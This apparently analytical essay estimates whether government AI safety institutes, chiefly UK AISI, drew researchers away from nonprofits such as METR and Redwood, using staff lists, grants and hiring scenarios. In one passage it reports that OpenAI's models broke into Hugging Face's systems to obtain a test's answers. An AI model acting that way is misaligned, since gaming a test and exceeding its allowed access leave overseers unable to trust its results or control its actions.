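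METR's accounts fit what Barnes said about money. In 2024 it spent $8.2 million of the $13.6 million it received, or about 60%. Charities often receive grants meant to last several years, so a surplus in one year doesn't prove that METR had more than it could use. Still, in its March advert for researchers, METR offered exceptional candidates pay "much higher" than the stated maximum of $450,000, which a group short of money would be unlikely to do. A research advert that METR (2026) posted on 10 March was still open in June.

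By September the top advertised salary had risen again. Ottenheimer (2026), in *METR DFIR Role*, criticised METR's advert for a specialist in cyberforensics, the investigation of computer break-ins, at $402,048 to $578,583. He objected that METR had just disclosed the theft of an access key, which cost it about $600,000 in computing credits, and that it had depended heavily on OpenAI's cooperation when it investigated an incident there. His criticism is more about METR's competence and independence than its pay. But the role requires a skill that cybersecurity firms also want, so at least part of the shortage had little to do with the supply of AI safety researchers.

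AISI was still looking for research directors and other senior staff at the same time, even though it could offer jobs in government, which METR cannot. If AISI had hired most of the experienced people METR wanted, its own shortage would probably have been milder.

A staff shortage at METR is evidence that the institutes drew people away only if it was worse than it would have been without them. Demand for METR's work had risen quickly. Governments, companies and even religious groups asked it for help, according to 金融界. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood to investigate. METR would have needed more investigators that summer even if nobody had resigned.

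McAleese counts about 600 people in the technical field, so fulfilling Parikh's wish would take more than 5,000 additional people. Closing AISI and sending all of its technical staff to nonprofits would supply just over 100. That would still make a great difference to METR, where ten more experienced researchers would be an increase of more than a quarter.

AISI's growth is a better argument for the crowding-out view. McAleese put AISI's technical staff at 50 in September 2025, and AISI reported more than 100 by the following summer. Over roughly the same year, METR added about four people. McAleese's figure for AISI may have been too low, but the difference in growth is hard to explain by measurement error alone. Capable people were evidently willing to do this sort of work, and AISI hired many more of them than METR did while paying much less.

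The difference could have arisen without METR losing anyone to AISI. AISI also hires junior engineers, specialists in cyberattacks and biology, and people who want to stay in London, while METR wants most of its technical staff in Berkeley. If those are the main reasons, most of AISI's recruits would never have been candidates for METR. METR could test this by counting the people who chose AISI after getting an offer or reaching a final interview at METR.

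### The 2026 dispute over prior safety work

In a 2026 online argument about which organisations had used up the field's supply of talent, Barnes wrote that METR had not used much of it, because only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical AI safety roles before joining. She added that she tracks this when hiring because she does not want to pull people away from other good work.

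Another commenter disagreed. The commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had been around AI safety for four to eight years. They named 14 of these people, including Barnes, and thought most would be working on a related project if METR did not exist. Barnes accepted that her first wording had overstated the case and added "full-time" to it. She then went through the names one by one.

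| Person | Earlier work that the commenter cited | Barnes's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Chan | Doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, then Redwood and ARC | Already in her count |
| Daniel Filan | Doctorate at the same center, and a podcast on AI risk | Already in her count, but not a central example |
| Ajeya Cotra | Worked on AI at the funder Open Philanthropy since at least 2018 | She had not counted grant-making, but thought it reasonable to do so |
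| Hjalmar Wijk | Two summer fellowships at research groups in 2019 | Joined partway through a doctorate; no full-time safety post |
| Megan Kinniment | Fellowship and projects at two research groups from 2020 | No full-time safety post |
| Nikola Jurkovic | Safety research and a student group at Harvard | Joined straight from his undergraduate degree |

Barnes also named David Rein, whom the commenter had missed, as the best example of someone who had previously worked full-time in technical safety. Rein, Chan and Filan make three, the upper end of her original estimate. She was willing to count herself as a fourth and was unsure about Thomas Kwa, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older safety group in Berkeley. She excluded several others because their earlier work was in operations, policy or grant-making.

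Barnes and the commenter mostly agreed on the facts but differed on what to count. According to her MATS profile, *Megan Kinniment*, Kinniment studied physics and then spent time at the Centre on Long-Term Risk and the Future of Humanity Institute, both of which studied risks from advanced AI. The commenter therefore considered her part of the AI safety field before she joined METR, but Barnes, who was asking about full-time posts, did not.

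Barnes's test works well for counting the employees other safety groups lost, but it misses people like Jurkovic. No employer lost him when he left Harvard, but a student who already did AI safety research would probably have looked for a job in it, and some other group might have hired him. Relocation depends on what a recruit would otherwise have done, and the commenter's test comes closer to measuring that. Its weakness is that people who want to work on AI safety do not always find a paid job. Barnes mentioned that more than one person on the list had personal circumstances that made other jobs hard to take.

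Relocations account for 9% of METR's 35 staff if the count is three, and 43% if it is 15 (the commenter's 14 plus Rein). If newcomers fill half the gaps left by relocations, the formula for net addition implies that ten METR hires would add 9.6 people to the field at the lower rate and 7.9 at the higher one. METR looks like a fairly good source of new talent on either count, although the higher estimate of relocations is about five times the lower.

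Nobody seems to have done a similar exercise for AISI. A survey of its staff would have the same problem, and it would have to cover about three times as many people. If AISI reported that 10% of its researchers came from full-time AI safety jobs, the true share of relocations could be several times higher, because many recruits come from fellowships and doctorates.

To illustrate a much larger drain, Barnes listed 30 people at Anthropic with several years' experience in technical safety. By her count, 21 had previously worked on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about roughly two, and thought there were probably as many again whom she was unsure about or who were less central examples.

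One participant agreed with her that METR had done no significant harm to the supply of technical safety talent, but said Anthropic had done massive harm. The participant also thought Google DeepMind's safety team had probably had a moderate negative effect, partly offset by the number of people who prefer to live in London. That preference also reduces whatever harm AISI did to METR.

Another participant thought the discussion was about the wrong kind of talent, because the field was shorter of generalists, founders and good communicators than of technical researchers. After the AI companies, people had most often gone to work at METR and Apollo, partly to develop "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to add safeguards if its models reach certain abilities. The participant considered that effort a failure but doubted that the people involved would now leave.

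AISI is much larger than METR or Apollo, as one reply objected, but its size doesn't show where its staff would otherwise have worked. The same reply suggested that the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, employed more of the generalists than METR did. If so, a nonprofit that needs a head of operations or policy may face more competition for hires from its own donors than from AISI.

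Barnes has an interest in the answer, since METR depends on donors and people who volunteer information, and they would rather it did not weaken other groups. But she names people and corrects her own wording, which makes her account more useful than a general assurance, and the tax filings support what she says about Roger, Sachan and Lin.

### Companies and institutes as rival employers

Barnes listed Ziegler among those from company safety teams. He had worked at OpenAI, but the filings also show that he was at Redwood from at least 2022 until June 2023, so at least four of the 30 had worked at Redwood. Only Christiano is publicly known to have made a comparable move from the main group of safety nonprofits to an institute.

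The four-to-one ratio exaggerates the difference, because Barnes set out to list people at Anthropic and nobody has made such a list for AISI. Many of the people she named, including Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, also left their previous jobs before any institute opened. Their moves are evidence that Anthropic has long attracted safety researchers, but they don't show what nonprofits lost after 2023.

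Anthropic did much of its recruiting from other companies. Fortune (2024) described it as the main beneficiary when AI specialists left their employers over safety concerns. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, was the latest of several leaders to make that move. Nonprofits lose no staff when someone goes from OpenAI to Anthropic, but they may lose a potential recruit, since people who leave OpenAI over safety might otherwise join METR or Redwood. Barnes, for example, left OpenAI in 2022 and founded a nonprofit.

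On the crowding-out view, a researcher who chose AISI over METR is a loss to METR, so one who chose Anthropic over METR must be too. McAleese counted 85 technical safety staff at the three largest American AI developers combined in 2025, and 50 at AISI. Barnes's list alone suggests that McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic is too low. Company safety teams were therefore probably the larger competitor for people with this background in 2025. AISI has since grown quickly, so the difference may now be smaller.

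Companies can also use shares to keep their staff, which institutes cannot. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Business Insider that METR pays salaries similar to those at AI companies but cannot offer shares. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set period. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares vested. Few people would do the same, so once researchers join a company, nonprofits may be unable to hire them for years.

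AISI hires on fixed-term contracts, so someone who joins for two years is soon looking for work again, and nonprofits get another chance to recruit them. So do companies. If a researcher leaves Redwood for AISI and then joins OpenAI, Redwood first loses them to AISI, but the OpenAI job makes the loss permanent. No public count of such moves seems to exist, so the worry that AISI leads nonprofit staff into companies is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

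The evidence suggests that the Berkeley nonprofits have lost staff mainly to companies. It is strongest for Redwood, where three of the five researchers with recorded leaving dates went on to Anthropic. It is much weaker for Apollo, because AISI and Google DeepMind both recruit in London and there is no comparable list of people who left Apollo or turned down a job there.

### Researchers who joined METR in autumn 2026

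People also left the companies for METR. Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join it. He explained his reasons early because Coxon had resigned that week. He expected competition to keep companies from investing enough in safety, and thought governments would not restrain AI development while only the companies could see what their newest systems were doing. At METR he wanted to show that outsiders could check the companies.

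Josh Engels left Google DeepMind at about the same time. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that he and Benton were going into independent safety research after raising concerns about increasingly capable systems. By late November, METR's technical staff included Engels and Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist in 2024. Benton appears in one version of METR's staff page from that month but not in another from about the same date, which is weak evidence that he had left.

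METR gained three experienced recruits, Benton, Engels and Greenblatt, in one season, when it had been growing by about four people a year. Benton and Engels were a gain for the nonprofits as a whole, but Greenblatt came from another nonprofit, Redwood. If he gave up his work there entirely, Redwood lost one of its most senior researchers, and by McAleese's count it had only about ten researchers. No government institute is publicly known to have taken anyone as senior from Redwood.

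None of the three moves directly added anyone to the AI safety field, but each could do so indirectly if the person's former employer hired a newcomer as a replacement. Benton reported that many safety researchers at companies feel trapped because they think less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. Those researchers evidently expect their employers to fill empty posts quickly. Companies may well do so, but an experienced researcher on a company's safety team is as hard to replace as one at a nonprofit.

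The recruits came to METR soon after the Hugging Face incident, which Benton cited as one of the events that worried him. Public attention to such incidents may fade. Painter thought that settled regulation would persuade more company employees to join METR. The US Congress was considering a bill that would require large AI developers to have outside safety audits, and METR could become one of the auditors. Working there would then offer some of the official standing that has so far been a reason to choose a government institute.

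## What the institutes returned through grants, tools and departing staff

METR competes with AISI for staff, but it also names AISI among its donors, without giving an amount, and says the two are partners. Other nonprofits and universities have received grants, contracts or free software from the institutes, and several people who worked at AISI have since joined or founded nonprofits. How much this makes up for lost staff depends on what each group was short of. METR says it could raise more money but cannot find enough people, so an experienced researcher from AISI would probably help it more than a grant.

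### AISI's grants

AISI's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems do what people intend. It chose 60 of more than 800 applications and brought the total funding to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. If a researcher costs £100,000 a year with overheads, the average grant of £450,000 would pay one person for four and a half years, and the whole programme would pay for 270 years of one researcher's work. The programme will probably create far fewer new posts than that suggests, since some of the money will go on computing or on professors who already have permanent jobs.

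The Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) was a lot of money for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, though the Alignment Project's grants may run for more than a year.

Governments provided only part of the money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a contribution of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that also supports METR directly. Some of these backers might otherwise have given the money directly to nonprofits, so £27 million may overstate what the programme added. METR refuses money from AI companies, so their contributions could also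 deter it from applying.

The three projects that AISI describes at length belong to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio; a team led by economists at Yale and MIT; and researchers at Stanford. The others come from fields including mathematics and cognitive science. This range of fields supports the added-talent view, because an economist who uses a grant to start working on AI control adds to the field without any nonprofit losing an employee.

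An earlier programme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, did little for the evaluation nonprofits. The government promised up to £8.5 million for it in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* lists 20 grants worth at most £200,000 each, or no more than £4 million in total. Seventeen of the 20 projects include a university, and none includes an evaluation nonprofit. Applicants had to be based in Britain, according to UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024), so METR and Redwood could not have led a project. Many of the subjects, such as the use of AI in courts, are also far from those groups' work.

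AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, accepts applications from universities and nonprofits in any country. UK AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research that would not happen without the money. METR's lowest advertised salary for running evaluations is about £213,000, so even the largest grant would not pay one of its evaluators for a year. The same grant could probably pay for a postdoc at a British university for two years.

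### Contracts and the staff time they take

The European AI Office buys some of its testing work from nonprofits. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a tender worth €9.08 million in six lots, five for particular kinds of risk and one for software to test AI agents. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, leads the group that won the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Its task, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, is to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of advanced models. SecureBio (2026), which develops tests for biological threats, is in the same group and had earlier won an award from CAISI. If the six lots were equal, each would be worth about €1.5 million, and FAR.AI would share its lot with at least four other organisations.

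METR has a contract with the same office to advise on methods for assessing whether people could lose control of AI systems. METR says the contract provides a small part of its income. One of the tender's lots covers the same subject, but METR does not say whether its contract came from that lot.

AISI also pays outsiders for research. *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, a notice on the British government's procurement site, Find Tender, records a contract that AISI concluded in July 2025 after receiving 18 bids. Many organisations evidently wanted the work, though the number of bids is a poor guide to how many could do it well.

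A contract adds staff only if the winner can hire them. If METR cannot find another evaluator, an existing employee has to do the EU work, and METR's own research slows down. METR might still think this worthwhile, because advising a regulator on loss of control is close to its mission. But it would be giving up scarce staff time for money it could have raised elsewhere. Groups that are short of money gain more from a contract. Redwood, which received almost no donations in 2024, could have used one that year to keep or replace researchers.

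Applying for grants takes time too. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) gave each shortlisted team four weeks to work on a full application with a sponsor at AISI. AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. If one person on each of the 41 unsuccessful teams spent half of those four weeks on the application, the teams together lost about a year and a half of work. Universities have offices that help with applications, but in a nonprofit of ten people the applicant may also lead the research. AISI expects progress reports from the winners and pays them monthly in arrears, so a small group must cover the first salaries itself.

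### Early partnerships

The British taskforce announced nine partner organisations in September 2023, in the same progress report that described its first researchers. *First Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the British technology trade body techUK, lists them. Five were nonprofits: ARC Evals, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, Redwood Research and RAND, a large American research organisation. The other four were companies: Advai, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific and Trail of Bits.

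Redwood and the Center for AI Safety appeared in the progress report twice, as partners and as places where the taskforce's researchers had gained experience. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the taskforce both its founders. Within a few months of starting the taskforce, the government was relying on these small groups for joint work as well as for people. techUK's summary doesn't include payments or hours, so it is unclear whether the partnership paid Redwood enough to fund new posts or took up its existing staff's time without pay.

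Some of this help continues. UK AISI lists Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, as one of seven expert advisers to the Alignment Project. The role probably takes little of his time, and it gives him some influence over which research the fund supports.

### Inspect and the demand for outside testing

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024. A tester gives it a set of tasks, chooses the model and the tools the model may use, and supplies a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the tasks and records each attempt, so the tester can see where the model failed and repeat the test on a newer model. Anyone can use and modify the software for free.

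Every evaluation group needs a testing platform like Inspect, and building one takes engineers away from designing tests. Suppose a nonprofit of thirty people has two engineers maintaining its own platform. If it switched to Inspect and one engineer could handle the remaining maintenance, the other could do different work. But the nonprofit would first have to rewrite its old tests, and it would then depend on the AI Security Institute (AISI) to maintain the software. AISI named no outside users when it released Inspect, so the announcement doesn't show how much work nonprofits saved.

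Shared software also makes it easier to change employers. An engineer who learned Inspect at AISI could start work quickly at any nonprofit that uses it, and AISI could just as easily recruit the nonprofit's engineers.

Critics of the institutes could argue that state testing reduces demand for independent testers. A developer has limited time before it releases a model and limited staff to help outsiders test it, so if it has already given AISI access, it might decide that one outside test is enough. Price is unlikely to be a reason to choose AISI over METR, because neither takes payment from AI companies. Lower demand would hurt a commercial tester more than METR, since a commercial tester needs paying customers.

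There is little sign so far that companies are replacing METR's tests with AISI's. METR has carried out pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and in 2026 it had more requests than it could handle. The New York Times reports that AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. If a company did switch, outsiders might therefore learn less about its model, even if AISI's test was just as good.

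### Irving's new nonprofit

In May 2026 Geoffrey Irving, by then AISI's chief scientist, announced that he would leave to start a nonprofit. In *Reflections on AISI* he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would continue to advise AISI. The nonprofit launched in June as Sequent and later renamed itself Resolution. Its alignment research combines mathematical theory with experiments, and it plans to automate much of the work with AI. Its founders want principled reasons to trust a superintelligent system before anyone trains one.

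Three of the seven founders came from AISI: Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The other four came from Timaeus, a smaller alignment group that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn. Resolution says more researchers from both groups have joined them but doesn't say how many. In December 2025, the civil service regulator approved a 24-month secondment to DSIT for a research scientist who appears to be Pfau. If so, he left with well over a year of the secondment remaining.

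Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called the grant the funder's biggest for technical AI safety, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). The $160 million total is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

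Irving's move is the best example of an institute returning staff to the nonprofits. AISI had not hired him from a nonprofit, and he might never have founded one without his time there, which changed his mind about independent research. The colleagues who followed him are a less clear case because Resolution doesn't say where they worked before AISI. The founders from Timaeus don't count as a return because they were already outside both government and the AI companies.

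AISI lost its chief scientist and several members of its Alignment Team in a short time. That team had run the Alignment Project and advised the people it funded. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* had told applicants to expect a new funding round in summer 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change. The departures are a plausible explanation, but a tighter budget or different priorities could also account for it. If the departures were the cause, the staff's move to Resolution also cut off a source of funding for other nonprofits and universities.

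Resolution could also take people from other nonprofits. It wants 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years, which would make it larger than METR was in the summer of 2026. It pays well above nonprofit norms and is looking for experienced researchers, who are the hardest to replace. The founders accept that they may worsen the shortage of people who could help start new organisations. They don't plan to recruit beginners who need a lot of supervision, so Resolution will do little directly to train replacements. Only a small part of its grant is for other groups' research.

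### Others who went to nonprofits

At least six people have moved from the British or American institute to a nonprofit, counting Resolution's founders.

| Name | Work at the institute | Nonprofit joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, AISI | Resolution |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Alignment Team, AISI | Resolution |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team, AISI | Resolution |
| Peter Wallich | Senior AI risk adviser, AISI | Constellation |
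| Tom Reed | Testing models before release, AISI | GovAI, then 80,000 Hours |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, CAISI | ARC, which he had left to join the government |

The table leaves out people who went to companies or, like David Krueger, returned to a university. It also leaves out the unnamed AISI researchers at Resolution, so the true number is higher.

Since leaving AISI, Wallich has managed the relaunch of Constellation's Astra Fellowship, which prepares people for AI safety research, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. If the fellowship brings in researchers from other fields, it may make it easier for nonprofits to replace staff they lost to AISI. While at AISI, he and a colleague developed training on advanced AI that reached more than 400 civil servants.

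Reed worked on AISI's tests of unreleased models, then joined GovAI, an AI policy think tank, and now hosts a podcast at 80,000 Hours. Nonprofits gained a former AISI tester, but he no longer tests models and did not join an evaluation group.

More people are publicly known to have left an institute for a nonprofit than to have resigned from one of the main safety nonprofits to join an institute. This comparison is probably misleading, because junior engineers, unlike founders and podcast hosts, rarely describe their careers in public. The returns also came late, so a group that lost someone in 2023 got no help with that year's work from a nonprofit that opened in 2026.

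### Stress and retention at AISI

Several AISI employees have taken mental health leave or sought professional counselling, according to *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report. Four people familiar with the matter attributed this partly to intense testing before each new model release, and also mentioned the strain of watching AI improve and spread faster than expected.

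The report gives no exact number, and taking leave is different from resigning. The absences still suggest that AISI may struggle to keep staff, because it has to test each important model when a company makes it available and cannot easily spread the work over quieter months. Nonprofits would not necessarily gain if these employees resigned. METR's evaluators study the same dangers and also work to companies' schedules, so people worn out by the job at AISI, including those it recruited from nonprofits, might prefer to leave AI safety altogether.

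Irving's experience was much happier. He calls AISI his favourite job so far and says some of the friction of working in government has eased. But he was a senior leader with unusual freedom, and he still advises AISI.

Wallich told GovInsider that rigid promotion rules annoy staff, and that security clearance is slow and difficult for experts who have not lived in Britain for long, which can keep them out of classified discussions. The clearance rules probably matter most to foreign specialists, including anyone AISI recruited from the Berkeley groups. When a two-year contract ends, such a researcher has a good reason to go back to California, where METR and Resolution are hiring.

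## An estimate of the researchers added and the staff lost

AISI is the only institute with enough technical staff, and enough public information about them, for a rough estimate of its net effect. Its published count of technical staff can stand for the number of people hired (H) in the formula for net addition. The share of relocations (r) and the share of gaps that newcomers fill (b) are guesses, though some evidence makes certain guesses more reasonable.

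### Three scenarios

The table applies the formula to 100 technical staff.

| Scenario | r | b | Relocations | Gaps filled by newcomers | Posts left empty | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly newcomers | 0.3 | 0.7 | 30 | 21 | 9 | 91 |
| Middle case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 75 |
| Mostly relocation, little backfill | 0.9 | 0.2 | 90 | 18 | 72 | 28 |

In the middle case, 100 × 0.5 = 50 people move. Newcomers fill 50 × 0.5 = 25 of the posts they leave and the other 25 stay empty, so the field gains 100 − 25 = 75 people. The other rows use the same calculation.

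The New York Times reported that AISI has only about 100 employees in total. If that is right and two thirds of them are technical, as in McAleese's count, H is about 67 and the three results fall to 61, 50 and 19. AISI's own figure for its technical staff is probably more reliable.

### How well the evidence supports r

METR is the best available comparison for the low value of r. Between 9% and 43% of its staff had relocated, depending on the definition, and 0.3 falls within that range. Some of AISI's staff also came from the intelligence agencies, and nonprofits may not have wanted them. A public health specialist commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an interview study of experienced professionals trying to enter the field, wrote that several people had told her that former government employees were too rule-bound for AI safety work.

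Two of the five named recruits who permanently left their previous positions already worked on AI safety or governance. That would put r at 0.4, close to the middle value, though five people are far too few to represent 100.

The high value would make sense if most of AISI's staff had trained for AI safety careers before they applied. MATS (2026) surveyed its former fellows in 2025 and found that the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations ranged from half to at least four fifths, depending on the cohort. People with successful careers in the field were more likely to reply, so the share among all former fellows is probably lower.

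An r of 0.9 also seems too high given the jobs AISI fills. A third of the better-paid appointments on the civil service register in 2025 were in software engineering or information security. If a third of all the technical staff held such jobs, and half of those people would never otherwise have worked on AI safety, r could be at most 1 − (1/3 × 1/2), or 0.83.

### How well the evidence supports b

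About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme, around 600 reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. The roughly 480 who reached the last stage but missed a place far outnumber the junior posts that AISI could have left empty at other groups, though someone ready for a training programme may not be ready for a job at METR.

Employers often leave posts empty even when many people apply. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for one job, and that one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates who seemed ready to advance. Yet posts stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather have a vacancy than risk hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the job-seekers interviewed came forward after the interviewers'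 first article, and many had backgrounds in policy, law or operations, so recruitment may go differently for research engineers.

Seniority gives another way to estimate b. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) found 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About 46% had explicitly senior titles, and only 6% were open to people at the start of their careers. Suppose 46% of relocated staff were senior and, using the earlier illustrative rates, newcomers fill 20% of senior gaps and 90% of the rest. Then b is 0.46 × 0.2 + 0.54 × 0.9, or 0.58. Senior jobs take longer to fill, so a count on a single day includes too many of them, and the true b could be higher. But much senior hiring happens without an advert, so the count also misses some senior jobs, and the true b could be lower.

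In the third scenario, b is 0.2 for everyone, so juniors are as hard to replace as research leaders. The MATS figures make that unlikely. The scenario also implies that without AISI, other employers would have had 72 more technical staff, an increase of about 13% on the roughly 550 McAleese counted outside AISI. The AI companies could have afforded that many, but the nonprofits probably could not. A net addition of 28 is therefore better treated as a lower limit than a forecast.

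### The loss to evaluation nonprofits

If five of AISI's 100 technical staff would otherwise have worked at evaluation nonprofits, and nobody replaced them, those groups have five fewer people. That is about one seventh of METR's 35 staff in August 2026, and more than METR added in the previous year. In the middle case the field would still have gained 75 people, so AISI could have greatly enlarged the field and still left METR smaller by a year's growth.

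No public record shows that five people made this choice, but the number is plausible. METR and Apollo (a company since early 2026) had 50 of the roughly 550 technical FTEs outside AISI in 2025, or 9%. If the people who relocated to AISI had instead joined other employers in proportion to each one's size, 9% of them would have gone to those two groups.

| Scenario | Relocations | Would have worked at METR or Apollo | Share of posts left empty | Staff lost |
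|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly newcomers | 30 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Middle case | 50 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Mostly relocation, little backfill | 90 | 8.1 | 0.8 | 6.5 |

AISI's work is much closer to METR's and Apollo's than to most other employers', so 9% is probably too low. Doubling it would double the estimated losses, to about 1.6, 4.5 and 13 people. But if the field was twice as large as McAleese counted, METR and Apollo's share of it was half as large, which would bring the losses back to about the figures in the table.

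The table also assumes that METR and Apollo replace people at the same rate as the field as a whole. They might do better by recruiting from other safety groups. Even then, if five posts each stayed open for eight months, the two groups would lose 40 months of work, or more than three years of one person's time.

### AISI and the growth of the field

If the field grew by 21% a year to reach 600 technical FTEs in September 2025, it had about 410 (600 ÷ 1.21²) two years earlier and added about 190. McAleese's total already includes 50 of AISI's staff, so adding AISI to the 190 would count those people twice.

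AISI's share of the 190 is less clear. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts all 50 AISI staff from 2023 onwards. McAleese suggested that a more realistic model would start each organisation with one person and add staff steadily. AISI would then contribute 49 people, or 26% of the 190, but other new groups would also grow, so the total increase would be larger and AISI's share smaller. If AISI instead grew to 50 from the 14 researchers the government counted in autumn 2023, it added 36 people, or 19% of the 190.

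Some of those people would have worked on AI safety anyway. In the middle case, AISI's 50 staff added a net 50 × 0.75, or about 38 people, so without AISI the field would have had about 562 technical FTEs in 2025 instead of 600. In the other two scenarios, the net additions are 46 and 14. AISI therefore made the technical field between 2% and 8% larger than it would have been.

The Institute for Law & AI's figures suggest that the field was larger than McAleese counted, in which case AISI accounted for a smaller share of its growth. If the field had 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025 and grew at the same rate, it added about 380 in two years, and AISI's 36 were less than a tenth of them.

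These figures don't include AISI's growth since then. If the field kept growing at 21% a year, it would have added another 126 people by September 2026. If McAleese's figure for AISI was accurate, AISI's growth from 50 to 100 would equal 40% of that increase.

### Changing one input at a time

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others at their values in the middle case, where the net addition is 75.

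| Input changed | Values tried | Calculation | Net addition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff (H) | 67 and 120 | 67 × 0.75; 120 × 0.75 | 50 and 90 | 40 |
| Share relocated (r) | 0.3 and 0.9 | 100 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5); 100 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) | 85 and 55 | 30 |
| Backfill (b) | 0.2 and 0.7 | 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8); 100 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) | 60 and 85 | 25 |

Headcount affects the total most, and AISI could remove that uncertainty by publishing an exact number. The net addition per hire stays at 0.75 whatever the headcount. A change of 0.1 in either of the two guesses, r and b, moves the middle result by five people, so r makes more difference only because its plausible range is wider.

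How much the guess for r matters depends on the guess for b. If b is 0.2, raising r from 0.3 to 0.9 cuts the net addition from 76 to 28. If b is 0.7, the same change cuts it only from 91 to 73.

### Giving senior researchers more weight

A headcount gives a research leader and a new graduate the same weight. Suppose instead that 30 of AISI's 100 technical staff are senior and that each counts as four juniors, because a senior researcher can supervise three others. Suppose also that 80% of the seniors and 40% of the juniors would have worked on AI safety anyway, and that the backfill rates are still 20% for seniors and 90% for juniors.

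| Group | Hired | Relocations | Posts left empty | Net addition | Weighted net addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | 30 | 24 | 19.2 | 10.8 | 43.2 |
| Junior | 70 | 28 | 2.8 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Total | 100 | 52 | 22 | 78 | 110.4 |

The 100 staff have a total weight of 30 × 4 + 70, or 190. Weighting reduces the net addition from 78% of AISI's staff to 58%. Even if all 30 seniors had relocated and nobody had replaced any of them, the seniors would add nothing but the juniors would still add 67.

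Weighting by seniority makes the evaluation nonprofits' loss look worse. If two of the five people they lost were senior, and each senior person counts as four junior posts, the loss equals 11 junior posts (2 × 4 + 3).

The net effect can become negative if people do less useful work at AISI than they would have done elsewhere. In the mostly relocation scenario, AISI employs ten newcomers and 90 people who would have worked on AI safety anyway, and other newcomers fill 18 of the 90 gaps left elsewhere. If each relocated person does a fraction p of the useful work they would have done elsewhere, the net effect is 10 + 90p + 18 − 90, which is negative when p is below 0.69. In the middle case, the net effect is 50 + 50p + 25 − 50, which is positive even if p is zero.

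There is little evidence about p. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says he began by spending about 80% of his technical advising on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, about 80% of it was broader advice to most of AISI's research teams. A senior researcher with that much influence could easily be more useful in government than in a group of ten, though the same may not be true of junior staff.

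### Data that would replace the guesses

A survey asking AISI's staff for their next-best job would improve the estimate most. It would measure r directly and show how many would have gone to METR, Apollo or a similar group. If 60 of 100 people replied and half named another AI safety job, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points, or four people in the net addition. The error could be larger if the people who didn't reply differed from those who did, or if some named jobs they would never have been offered.

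Similar surveys already exist. MATS asks its former fellows where they work and how the programme helped them, and could also ask which job they would otherwise have taken. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) drew on answers from 38 leaders of AI organisations about whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. The same leaders could report how many candidates turned down their offers and went to a government institute instead.

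The most useful records for b would show how long each post stayed open and whether a newcomer filled it, with separate figures for senior posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of published material, found only anecdotal evidence that groups struggle to find leaders and founders.

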